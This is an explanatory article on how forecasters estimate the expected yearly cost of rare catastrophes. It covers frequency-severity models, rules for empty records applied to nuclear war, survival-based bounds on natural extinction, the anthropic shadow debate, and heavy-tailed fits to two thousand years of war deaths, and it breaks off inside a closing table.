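# How forecasters estimate the expected cost of rare catastrophes from trends

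## Frequency, severity and expected cost

The expected cost of a rare catastrophe is the average loss it causes per year across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability and including those in which nothing happens. Insurers use it to price policies, governments to budget for disasters, and researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole to compare those threats. Calculating it requires estimates of how often the catastrophe happens and how much harm it does. An insurer can estimate both for house fires from its claims records. Nuclear war and pandemics far worse than any in memory have few or no recorded cases, so forecasters have to work from smaller events and their trends, models of how a disaster would unfold, or expert opinion. Catastrophe caused by powerful AI is the extreme case because it has no record at all.

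### Rates, probabilities and trends

The *yearly rate*, written λ, is the expected number of events a year. *Severity*, written X, is the harm one event does, measured in deaths or money. Severity varies from event to event, so forecasters describe it with a probability distribution with mean E[X].

An *exceedance probability* is the probability that harm of at least a given size occurs in a given period. The *return period* is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability. In PreventionWeb's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2013*, a United Nations survey of disaster risk, a 1-in-200-year event is one whose size has a 0.5% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year.

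The gaps between "100-year floods" are irregular, although people often take the phrase to mean one flood every 100 years. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) points out in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a thousand years of river data would hold about ten such floods, with gaps of 15 years or fewer in one stretch and 150 or more in another. In 98 years of measurements on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years.

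To turn a yearly probability into a probability over several years, start from the years in which nothing happens. If the event has probability p each year, a year passes without it with probability 1 − p. If p stays constant and the years are independent, n years in a row pass without it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Using this formula, USGS calculates that a house on the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century, the same 1% annual risk gives a 63% chance of at least one flood, whereas adding up the annual risks would give 100%. The formula can also convert a long-term probability into an annual one. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance this century implies a chance of about 0.105% a year, provided the risk is the same every year. That is a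 strong assumption for a hazard that depends on fast-changing technology.

Unlike a probability, a rate can be larger than one. When events arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). For rare events, this probability nearly equals the rate. For example, it is 0.00995 when λ = 0.01.

A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and forecasters use it as a starting point. The *reference class* is the set of past cases they count. The choice is easy for floods at a river gauge, where the obvious cases are the yearly peaks recorded there. According to USGS's *Floods*, a frequency analysis needs at least ten years of these peaks, and hydrologists have more confidence in thirty. For a war between nuclear powers, a forecaster could count all wars, only wars between great powers, or only the years since 1945.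 Each choice gives a different base rate, and the forecaster cannot tell from the data which is right.

A *trend* is a lasting change in the yearly rate or in severity, as distinct from a run of good or bad luck. Dams and paving change rivers, so the size of a 100-year flood may change within a generation. According to USGS, building on open land enlarges frequent, minor floods much more than 25- to 100-year floods, because in a major flood the soil is already saturated and rain runs off it much as it runs off a car park. Someone who tracked only the minor floods on such a river would find a steep trend and would be wrong to extend it to the major ones. The same mistake is possible with other hazards.

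### The expected-cost formula

Actuaries derive expected cost from what they call the collective risk model, which the chapter *Aggregate Loss Models* sets out in the open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018). Let N be the number of events in a year, and X₁, X₂ and so on the harm from each. The total loss for the year is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Suppose for a moment that N is known to be n. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the expected total is n × E[X]. In reality N varies from year to year, so take the average of N × E[X] over all its possible values. The mean of N is λ by definition, which leaves

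E[S] = λ × E[X].

Expected yearly cost is the yearly rate times the mean severity.

The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the severity distribution except that its mean is finite. It also assumes that all events draw their severity from the same distribution, and that the number of events in a year is independent of their size. The last assumption can fail. If one war makes further wars both more likely and more deadly, a forecaster has to model frequency and severity jointly. Where it holds, frequency and severity can change separately. *Loss Data Analytics* gives the examples of an insurer that relaxes its underwriting standards, which may bring more claims of the same size, and of inflation, which makes each claim more expensive without adding any.

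### A world with two kinds of disaster

In a hypothetical world, small disasters happen ten times a year and kill 1,000 people each, and a large disaster happens once a century on average and kills 10 million.

| | Small disasters | Large disasters | All disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate (λ) | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| Mean deaths per event (E[X]) | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | about 10,989 |
| Expected deaths a year (λ × E[X]) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 |

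Large disasters account for ten times as many expected deaths as the small ones that get most of the news coverage. Someone who lives eighty years in this world has a 45% chance of never seeing a large disaster.

For simplicity, this example assumes that exactly ten small disasters happen each year. About 99 years in 100 then have 10,000 deaths, which is also the median yearly loss. The mean yearly loss is 110,000 deaths, eleven times the median. No single year is close to that mean, because each has either 10,000 deaths or a little over 10 million. Individual disasters show a similar gap, with a median of 1,000 deaths and a mean of almost 11,000, although only one disaster in 1,001 kills more than 1,000 people. Severity distributions like this one, in which a few events account for most of the total harm, have a *heavy tail*.

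The standard deviation of the yearly death toll is about a million, nine times the mean. For events that arrive at random at a constant rate, *Aggregate Loss Models* gives the variance of the yearly total as λ × E[X²], where λ is the expected number of events per year and X is the number of deaths from one event. The large disasters contribute 0.01 × (10 million)², or 10¹², to the variance, and the square root of that is a million.

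Disaster agencies report two summary figures, the average annual loss and the probable maximum loss. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk* defines the average annual loss as the expected loss per year over all possible events, which is the same as the expected cost. The probable maximum loss is the loss at a chosen return period. In the two-disaster world, it is 10,000 deaths at a return period of 50 years and just over 10 million at 200 years, so it includes the large disaster only if the chosen return period is long enough.

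In this example, the average annual loss is sensitive to the rate of large disasters, which is hard to estimate. If a forecaster expects two large disasters a century instead of one, expected deaths rise from 110,000 a year to 210,000, and a hundred years of records would hardly be enough to tell the two rates apart. Halving the small disasters would halve the deaths in a typical year and be obvious within a few years, but it would lower expected deaths only from 110,000 a year to 105,000. PreventionWeb describes the average annual loss as a metric with low sensitivity to uncertainty, though that is probably fair where frequent losses make up most of the total.

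### Why a probability needs a threshold and a period

The chance of a catastrophe in that world depends on the death toll used to define one. If the threshold is 1,000 deaths, a catastrophe is certain every year. If it is 10 million, the chance is 1% a year and 63% a century. If it is a tenth of a population the size of ours, roughly 800 million people, the chance is zero.

Published definitions of a catastrophe differ widely. *Extinction of the human species* cites Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of the death of 10% of the world's population. Most surveys of forecasters use the 10% figure, usually with the deaths falling within five years, and call such an event a *global catastrophe*. A forecast probability can't be compared with another unless both state a threshold and a period.

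Seth Baum of GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, takes this further in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). Some studies set the minimum for an existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation, and others at human extinction. Wherever the minimum lies, Baum argues, the probability of catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds it, so nobody can estimate that probability without also studying severity. For a single hazard he writes it as a product:

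P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity ≥ threshold, given the event).

For nuclear war, P(event) depends on how wars start. The other term, the probability that a war brings collapse, depends on how well the survivors cope afterwards, which takes a different kind of research. Two forecasters could both put the yearly probability of collapse through nuclear war at 0.1%, one from a 1% chance of war and a 10% chance that war brings collapse, and the other from a 10% chance of war and a 1% chance that it brings collapse. They would disagree tenfold about how often nuclear war happens and so, very probably, about the expected deaths.

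A threshold such as "collapse of civilisation" adds further uncertainty that a death count avoids, because nobody knows how much destruction would cause a collapse.

### Where the probabilities come from

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rates ten methods for producing such claims. It defines risk as probability times expected severity but examines only the probability.

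The simplest method is to count past events and divide by time. Researchers have done this for asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear war, among others. If an event has never happened, they can fit a distribution to smaller events of the same kind and use it to estimate the chance of a huge one, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did for deaths from biological weapons. They can also multiply the probabilities along a chain of steps that have each happened before. Beard and colleagues value these methods because they are easy to apply and give a starting estimate that later evidence can revise, but they warn against mistaking clarity for objectivity. In one of their examples, two groups of researchers estimated the risk that influenza research sets off a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their probabilities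 differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Causal models go into more detail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could produce it, which also shows where prevention would help. A Bayesian network also traces a disaster to its causes, but lets their probabilities depend on one another, so it can represent a common cause behind several failures and use evidence from near misses. Other researchers adapt large existing models, such as those for influenza or climate. Beard and colleagues rate this approach highly when specialists do it well, but are sceptical of low-effort imitations.

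Expert judgement ranges from one person's guess to structured procedures such as the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over two or more rounds, and between rounds a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Of the sources in the review, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. The reviewers considered AI a prime candidate for more structured methods because unstructured surveys dominated the field at the time.

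The ratings that Beard and colleagues gave seven of the ten methods are their own informal assessments:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies, fitted distributions and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Nuclear war, AI |
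| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | None yet |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Existential risk overall, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk overall |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk overall |

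Baum noticed that, in these ratings, the methods that give better results are harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but replied that researchers in the field could easily improve on both counts. Their review supports this, since many estimators had not stated their uncertainty or explained their reasoning, though either would have taken little extra effort.

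Baum also doubts that every risk needs to be quantified. An action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and the people who make important decisions often do so without any estimate. He thinks quantifying a risk is worth the effort when the result could change what somebody does.

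## Estimating a probability from few or no past events

No country has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since August 1945. Dividing zero attacks by the 81 years since then gives a yearly rate of zero, which hardly anyone believes. Forecasters have several rules for estimating a rate when the record contains no events. For nuclear attacks, two common rules give yearly rates of 0.6% and 1.2%, and a third gives an upper bound of 3.7%.

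### Three rules for an empty record

*Laplace's rule of succession* treats each year as a trial in which an attack either happens or doesn't. After s attacks in n years, the probability of one in the next year is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

With s = 0 and n = 81, the formula gives 1/83, or about 1.2%. The derivation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and updates it on the record using Bayes's theorem. The formula is the average of the updated distribution. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without.

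A forecaster can instead model attacks as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of T years without an attack is then e^(−λT). The *Jeffreys prior* weights each possible rate in proportion to 1/√λ, which favours low rates. Multiplying it by the chance of 81 years without an attack gives a distribution for λ with a mean of 0.5/81, or about 0.6% a year, the same rate as half an attack in 81 years.

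The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the annual rate, λ, at 95% confidence, and needs no prior. The chance of 81 years without an event is e^(−81λ). Setting this to 5% gives a λ of about 3/81, or 3.7%, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. At any higher rate, a run this long would have had less than a 5% chance. Since 3.7% is an upper bound rather than a best estimate, it doesn't contradict the two lower figures.

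Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior give different answers from the same data because they start from different prior beliefs. Laplace's rule uses a uniform prior, which is hard to defend for rare events. It gives an attack a 50% chance in the first year and gives 81 consecutive quiet years a 1 in 82 chance. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects that a uniform prior gives the range from 0 to 0.0001 the same weight as the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457, when the lower range deserves more because it covers many processes that succeed only in rare edge cases. In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on the same forum, one contributor suggests choosing a lower first-year probability based on comparable cases or common sense. This is probably an improvement, but it brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

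### Removing the choice of time unit

Laplace's rule also gives different answers for the same history depending on how long the forecaster makes each trial. Counting the 81 years as one trial gives a 33% chance of an attack in the next 81 years, while counting them as 81 yearly trials gives just under 50%.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, trace the disagreement to the priors: a uniform prior on the chance per year isn't a uniform prior on the chance per decade. They looked for a prior on λ that stays the same when the unit of time changes, and found that it has to be proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, this prior gives the chance of no event in the next t years as

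(1 + t/T)^(−S).

With S = 0 the formula equals 1, so an event that had never happened would be certain not to happen. Sevilla and Erdil repair this by adding one imaginary event:

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)).

For S = 0 they reach the same result by another route, cutting Laplace's trials into ever shorter pieces.

After 81 years without a nuclear attack, the formula gives a 1.2% chance of one in the next year, 11% in the next ten years and 50% in the next 81. The 81-year figure is lower than the 63% that a constant 1.2% a year would give, because each further year without an attack would be evidence for a lower rate. Sevilla and Erdil concede that the imaginary event makes low rates artificially unlikely. They expect the rule to perform badly when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

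If an event has happened once, the estimate depends on where the record starts. A forecaster might start the nuclear record at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because that was the first attack. Such a record always contains an attack, so its presence carries no information, and Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving it out of the count. Laplace's rule then still gives 1.2%. If the record instead starts with the first nuclear test, three weeks earlier, and the bombings count as one event, Laplace's rule gives 2/83, or 2.4%, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.9%, and the 95% upper bound rises to 5.9%. Moving the start by three weeks doubles the Laplace estimate and triples the Jeffreys estimate.

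The choice of rule matters less when there are more past events to use. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil calculated the chance of at least one such earthquake within about seven and a half years. With data from the last three earthquakes, their prior gave 62% and Laplace's rule gave 76%. With data from the last fourteen, the figures were 56% and just over 60%.

### How the estimate falls while the world stays the same

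Each quiet year lowers the estimate a little. An 82nd year would move Laplace's figure from 1/83 to 1/84, or from 1.20% to 1.19%, and halving it would take another 83 years. The fall was much faster at the start:

| Years without an attack | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1955) | 8.3% | 5.0% | 30% |
| 20 (1965) | 4.5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 40 (1985) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 7.5% |
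| 81 (2026) | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.7% |

All three columns fall about seven- or eightfold because the forecaster has seen more years without an attack. A constant true rate of 1% a year could have produced the same numbers, since it gives a 44% chance of 81 years without an attack. The fall is therefore not evidence that leaders have become more careful or weapons safer. Showing that would require a separate test for a change in the rate of war. An attack tomorrow would double Laplace's figure to 2.4%, again without any change in the true rate.

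Even 81 years without an event is weak evidence about whether the annual rate is 0.1% or 1%. The chance of such a record is about 92% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one, so the data favour the lower rate by only about two to one. A forecaster who already strongly favoured either rate has little reason to change their view.

### Natural extinction and humanity's long survival

Humanity's record of surviving natural hazards is thousands of times longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to put an upper bound on the yearly probability of human extinction from all natural causes combined, including asteroids and volcanoes. Like the rule of three, their method rejects yearly rates that would make such a long survival very unlikely.

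*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, the species would have had about a 10% chance of surviving that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat 1 in 87,000 as an upper bound with modest confidence. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving would have been about one in a million, so they treat that rate as almost certainly too high. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the modest-confidence bound to 1 in 870,000 a year.

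Other evidence is consistent with the bounds on the extinction rate for *Homo sapiens*. The researchers cite estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below those bounds, and the fossil record shows a mass extinction only about once every 30 million years. One estimate of the rate of supervolcanic eruptions, one every 17,000 years, is close to the looser bound and exceeds the stricter ones. But an eruption need not cause extinction, and people in southern Africa appear to have thrived before and after the huge Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

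The bound applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over that time. Early humans' survival over 200,000 years is evidence about the risk from volcanoes, but not about the risk from nuclear weapons, which they never faced. The same calculation for the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons gives a modest-confidence bound on extinction by nuclear war of 2.8% a year, or about 1 in 35, which is some 2,500 times weaker than the bound for natural causes. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI, and it is also disputed whether any reference class exists for AI.

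Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the new risks are larger than the natural ones. As an example, they cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, those odds would put that year's extinction risk at more than four times even the 1-in-14,000 bound. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a contested assumption. James Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no credible nuclear war would kill everyone.

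Modern conditions can also make an old hazard worse. Air travel spreads diseases that might once have died out locally, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear strike. *Extinction of the human species* reports Seth Baum's caution that the survival estimate leaves out such interactions with the fragility of modern civilisation. The bound is still of some use, because anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction through a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern life has raised it at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the strictest bound.

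### Whether survivors see a biased record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that forecasters underestimate the risk of the worst natural catastrophes because only survivors can study the historical record.

1. Forecasters estimate the rates of many natural catastrophes largely from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash.
2. A severe enough catastrophe would have killed humanity or its ancestors, leaving nobody to study the traces.
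3. Every record that anyone can study therefore comes from a planet that escaped such a catastrophe.
4. Planets with few dangerous events are more likely to escape, so the frequency in the records that people study tends to be lower than the true rate. The deadlier the type of event, the larger the gap.
5. Estimates based on these records are therefore too low, and they deserve no confidence at all for events that nobody could survive.

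Suppose a supervolcanic eruption has probability P = 0.5 of happening in a given period, and humanity has probability Q = 0.1 of surviving it. Of 200 planets like Earth, 100 have the eruption, and people survive on ten of those. People also survive on the 100 planets without an eruption. Only ten of the 110 planets with survivors, or 1 in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past, although the true probability is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. In general, the true probability is (1 − P + PQ)/Q times the frequency among planets with survivors, and this factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

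The bias matters most when the evidence comes from Earth alone. Counts of asteroids, or of exploding stars in other galaxies, don't depend on what happened on this planet. In a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with greater energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice. The date of Earth's formation is better evidence that such disasters are rare, because if they were frequent, observers would probably find themselves on a planet that formed earlier.

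In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts that, for a known eruption rate, survivors should expect to find fewer past eruptions than the rate implies. But he denies that survivors should therefore adjust their estimates of the rate upwards. In his view, anyone who does so neglects a base rate, because long survival is strong evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.

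Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find one eruption in eleven periods, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. Two possible values of P, the chance of an eruption in each period, are 1/2 and 1/11, the frequency they observed. Surviving all eleven periods is 281 times more likely if P is 1/11. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is 3.9 times more likely if P is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Taken together, the evidence favours 1/11 by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

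The algebra is short. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, with survival every time, is

C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods. The deadliness of eruptions enters only through Q^k, which is the same for every value of P and so cannot favour one over another. What remains is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin from a series of tosses.

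Thomas rejects an analogy with fishing that seems to support the opposite view. In the analogy, a net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is no guide to how many small fish are in the pond. He argues that the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with the fish, whereas the length of human history has a lot to do with how often catastrophes strike. He also imagines two observers who know the same history: Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who has watched it from a safe distance. Jill could have seen humanity die out, so her record has no gap and she can estimate the eruption rate in the ordinary way. Thomas sees no reason why Jack's estimate should differ from hers.

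Thomas assumes that people should match their degree of belief to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. He acknowledges that this premise is controversial. Philosophers disagree about it in other puzzles, including the "doomsday argument", which infers a shorter future for humanity from a person's place in the order of births. If the premise is false, some form of the bias could return.

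The dispute makes little difference to the survival bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long humans needed to develop science. In the simplest, the correction loosens the bounds by at most a factor of two, because if extinction were very likely each year, the species that did develop science would mostly have done so early and would see a short past. The bound fails only if early science was almost impossible. They find that implausible, partly because some Africans were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake. The dispute matters even less for the nuclear record, because if 99.9% of nuclear wars leave survivors, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a correction of at most 0.1%.

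### Near misses and the chance of escalation

A count of nuclear attacks ignores the crises and false alarms that might have led to one. Analysts who want to use them split the yearly rate in two:

yearly rate of nuclear war = yearly rate of near misses × chance that a near miss escalates.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. If the list spans 1945 to 2018, that is about 0.8 incidents a year. If each incident had a 1% chance of escalating to nuclear war, the yearly rate would be about 0.8%. Chances of 0.1% and 10% would give yearly rates of about 0.08% and 8%. Baum and colleagues did not give a probability themselves because they thought it would take more detailed analysis than one paper can hold.

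A forecaster might estimate the chance of escalation from the incidents themselves. Sixty near misses without a war give a chance of 1/62 per incident by Laplace's rule. Multiplying by 0.8 near misses a year gives about 1.3% a year, the same as applying the rule to 73 years without war and ignoring the near misses. The number of incidents cancels out because a longer list raises the rate of near misses but lowers the estimated chance that each escalates. Adding incidents therefore improves the estimate only if the forecaster can judge separately how close each one came to war.

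Those judgements differ widely. Kennedy put the odds for the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at up to 1 in 100 when he gave his estimate 26 years later. If the crisis is counted as one in 81 years, Kennedy's odds add between 0.4% and 0.6% to the yearly rate, and Bundy's add up to about 0.01%. Neither man knew when he gave his estimate that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Scouras doubts that this information settles the matter, since both could have allowed for such incidents.

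More elaborate calculations depend on the same judgements. In *What Are the Odds?*, Carl Lundgren (2013) considered three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war. He used Bayes's theorem to put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50%, or a little over 1% a year. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the probability of war through a Cuban-type crisis in 2008. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, an article from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, gives his estimate as 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range, while Scouras's table gives it as 0.2% to 1%.

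Even the number of near misses is uncertain, because governments keep much of the evidence secret. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) found little public data on how often US and Russian warning systems had raised alarms.

Even with better records, people could disagree about what a near miss shows. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, concludes that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. A reader who infers that people reliably stop short of nuclear war would assign the next incident a low chance of escalation, while one who infers that the world was lucky in who was on duty would assign it a high chance.

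Experts have also disagreed when asked directly for the overall probability. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 of them for the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and only 18 chose the most common range, 1–9%. Sevilla and Erdil's formula, applied to the previous sixty years without such an attack, would have given 14%.

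## Why past averages understate the cost of heavy-tailed events

An error in the estimated mean severity causes a proportional error in the expected cost. The obvious estimate is the *sample mean*, the average harm of the events on record. For heavy-tailed hazards such as war, it is usually too low because a few enormous events account for much of the true mean, and most records are too short to contain them.

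### Power laws

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the *power law*, or Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size x_min, the probability that an event is at least as large as x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x_min/x)^α.

The *tail exponent* α sets how quickly larger events become rare. Doubling the size divides the probability of an event at least that large by 2^α, so such events are half as common if α = 1 and a quarter as common if α = 2. The ratio is the same from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 as from 10 million to 20 million. Many papers report the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1.

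To find the mean, start from x_min, which every event reaches, and add the integral of (x_min/x)^α over all larger sizes. If α is greater than 1, the integral is x_min/(α − 1), which gives

E[X] = x_min + x_min/(α − 1) = α × x_min/(α − 1).

If α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the mean is infinite. The average of any actual record is still finite, but it never converges and tends to keep rising as more events are added.

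| Tail exponent (α) | Median event | Mean event | Share of expected harm from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × x_min | 1.5 × x_min | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 × x_min | 2 × x_min | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 × x_min | 3 × x_min | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 × x_min | 11 × x_min | 66% |
| 1 or less | 2 × x_min or more | infinite | – |

When α falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the median rises by less than a fifth, but the mean nearly quadruples. A forecaster who looks only at ordinary events could easily confuse a hazard with α = 1.5 and one with α = 1.1.

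### Why most records have a low average

Suppose a hazard has α = 1.1 and the record holds 100 events. The true mean is 11 times x_min, and 53% of it comes from the largest 0.1% of events, each at least 534 times x_min. The record has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of including none of these. If it includes none, its expected average is only 5.1 times x_min, less than half the true mean.

In the other 10% of records, a single event of this kind adds at least 5.3 times x_min to the average, and usually much more. The sample mean is correct when averaged over all possible records, but a forecaster has only one record, and its average will probably be too low. Collecting more data helps slowly, because a record would need about 700 events for an even chance of including one from the top thousandth.

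A better approach is to estimate the shape of the tail from all the large events on record and calculate the mean from that shape. This allows for events larger than any that have happened, but it depends on the pattern among recorded events continuing at larger sizes.

### Fitting only the tail

Few hazards follow a power law from their smallest event to their largest. Statisticians therefore choose a threshold u and model only the excess above it, usually with the *generalised Pareto distribution*. For an event larger than u, the probability that it exceeds u by more than w is

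P(X − u > w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter σ sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. The ordinary power law is the special case σ = ξu. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−w/σ), a thin tail in which very large events are extremely rare. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible size. A forecaster who fits this distribution therefore doesn't have to assume that the tail is heavy.

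Forecasters use a threshold because, by the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This holds for a large class of distributions, whatever their shape among ordinary events. The theorem does not apply below the threshold, where records are also more likely to be incomplete.

Forecasters also have to choose how high to set the threshold, because the theorem doesn't give a value. If the threshold is too low, ordinary events distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, too few events are left to fit. One common check is to plot the average excess, which is the average amount by which events above the threshold exceed it, against the threshold and look for the point where it starts to rise in a straight line. Under a power law with α = 1.5, for example, conflicts that pass one million deaths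 exceed that number by two million on average, and those that pass ten million exceed it by twenty million.

### Two thousand years of war deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied these methods to 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They counted civilians as well as soldiers and included the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Many of the death tolls are very uncertain. For example, estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million.

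Cirillo and Taleb first rescaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, about 7.2 billion. The 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 228 million, and the 38 million deaths of China's Three Kingdoms wars, nearly 19% of everyone then alive, become 1.35 billion. The Three Kingdoms figure alone would add 2.4 million to the average across all 565 conflicts. Those wars went on for decades, so it is doubtful whether they should count as one event. Cirillo and Taleb recognise that historians often combine separate wars under a single name, but point out that any rule for splitting them would be arbitrary.

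They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to conflicts above a threshold of 25,000 deaths in the raw data and 145,000 in the rescaled data. The estimates of ξ were 1.50 and 1.59, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.13. The corresponding tail exponents, 0.67 and 0.63, are low enough for the mean to be infinite. The conclusion that ξ exceeds 1 doesn't depend on any particular war. When the researchers randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and repeated this 100,000 times, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of cases.

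An infinite mean is impossible here, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb wanted to keep the heavy tail they had found and still impose this limit. Their solution was to stretch the scale on which they measured deaths. If Y is the rescaled death toll, L the threshold and H the cap of 7.2 billion, they replaced Y with

Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This changes the toll of almost every war in the data very little. A toll of 72 million becomes 72.4 million. But half the cap, 3.6 billion, becomes 5 billion, 99% of the cap becomes 33 billion, and the cap itself becomes infinite. Z therefore has no upper limit, and a generalised Pareto distribution can describe it without allowing death tolls above the cap. The fitted ξ for Z was again 1.59.

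The last step was to convert the fitted distribution of Z back into deaths and calculate its mean. With α = 1/ξ and k = σ/H, this is

E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e^(αk) × (αk)^α × Γ(1 − α, αk),

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral that software can evaluate. The result is finite because every value of Z corresponds to a toll below the cap. Cirillo and Taleb call it the *shadow mean*. For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths they report 36.9 million, against a sample mean of 17.7 million. If the shadow mean is right, a forecaster who used the historical average would understate the expected cost of such wars by half.

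### How much depends on the cap

The shadow mean of 36.9 million is probably too precise and perhaps too high. The formula gives that figure only if α is rounded to 0.6. With the fitted value of 0.63, the shadow mean is about 30 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean instead of 2.1 times. Statistical uncertainty matters more than the rounding, since lowering ξ by one standard error gives 21 million and raising it by one gives 41 million.

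Cirillo and Taleb tested the cap by raising it to 9 billion, which increased their shadow mean only to 40.4 million. They regard the result as stable for any cap between 6 and 9 billion. That test moves the cap but keeps the same smooth approach to it, and other ways of imposing a limit are just as consistent with the data. A forecaster could cut the distribution off at the cap and spread the lost probability over smaller wars. Or every war that would have passed the cap could count as killing everyone. The choice makes a considerable difference, as these results from the same fitted ξ and σ show:

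| Treatment of the largest wars | Mean deaths per conflict |
|---|---|
| Cut-off at half the world's population | 16 million |
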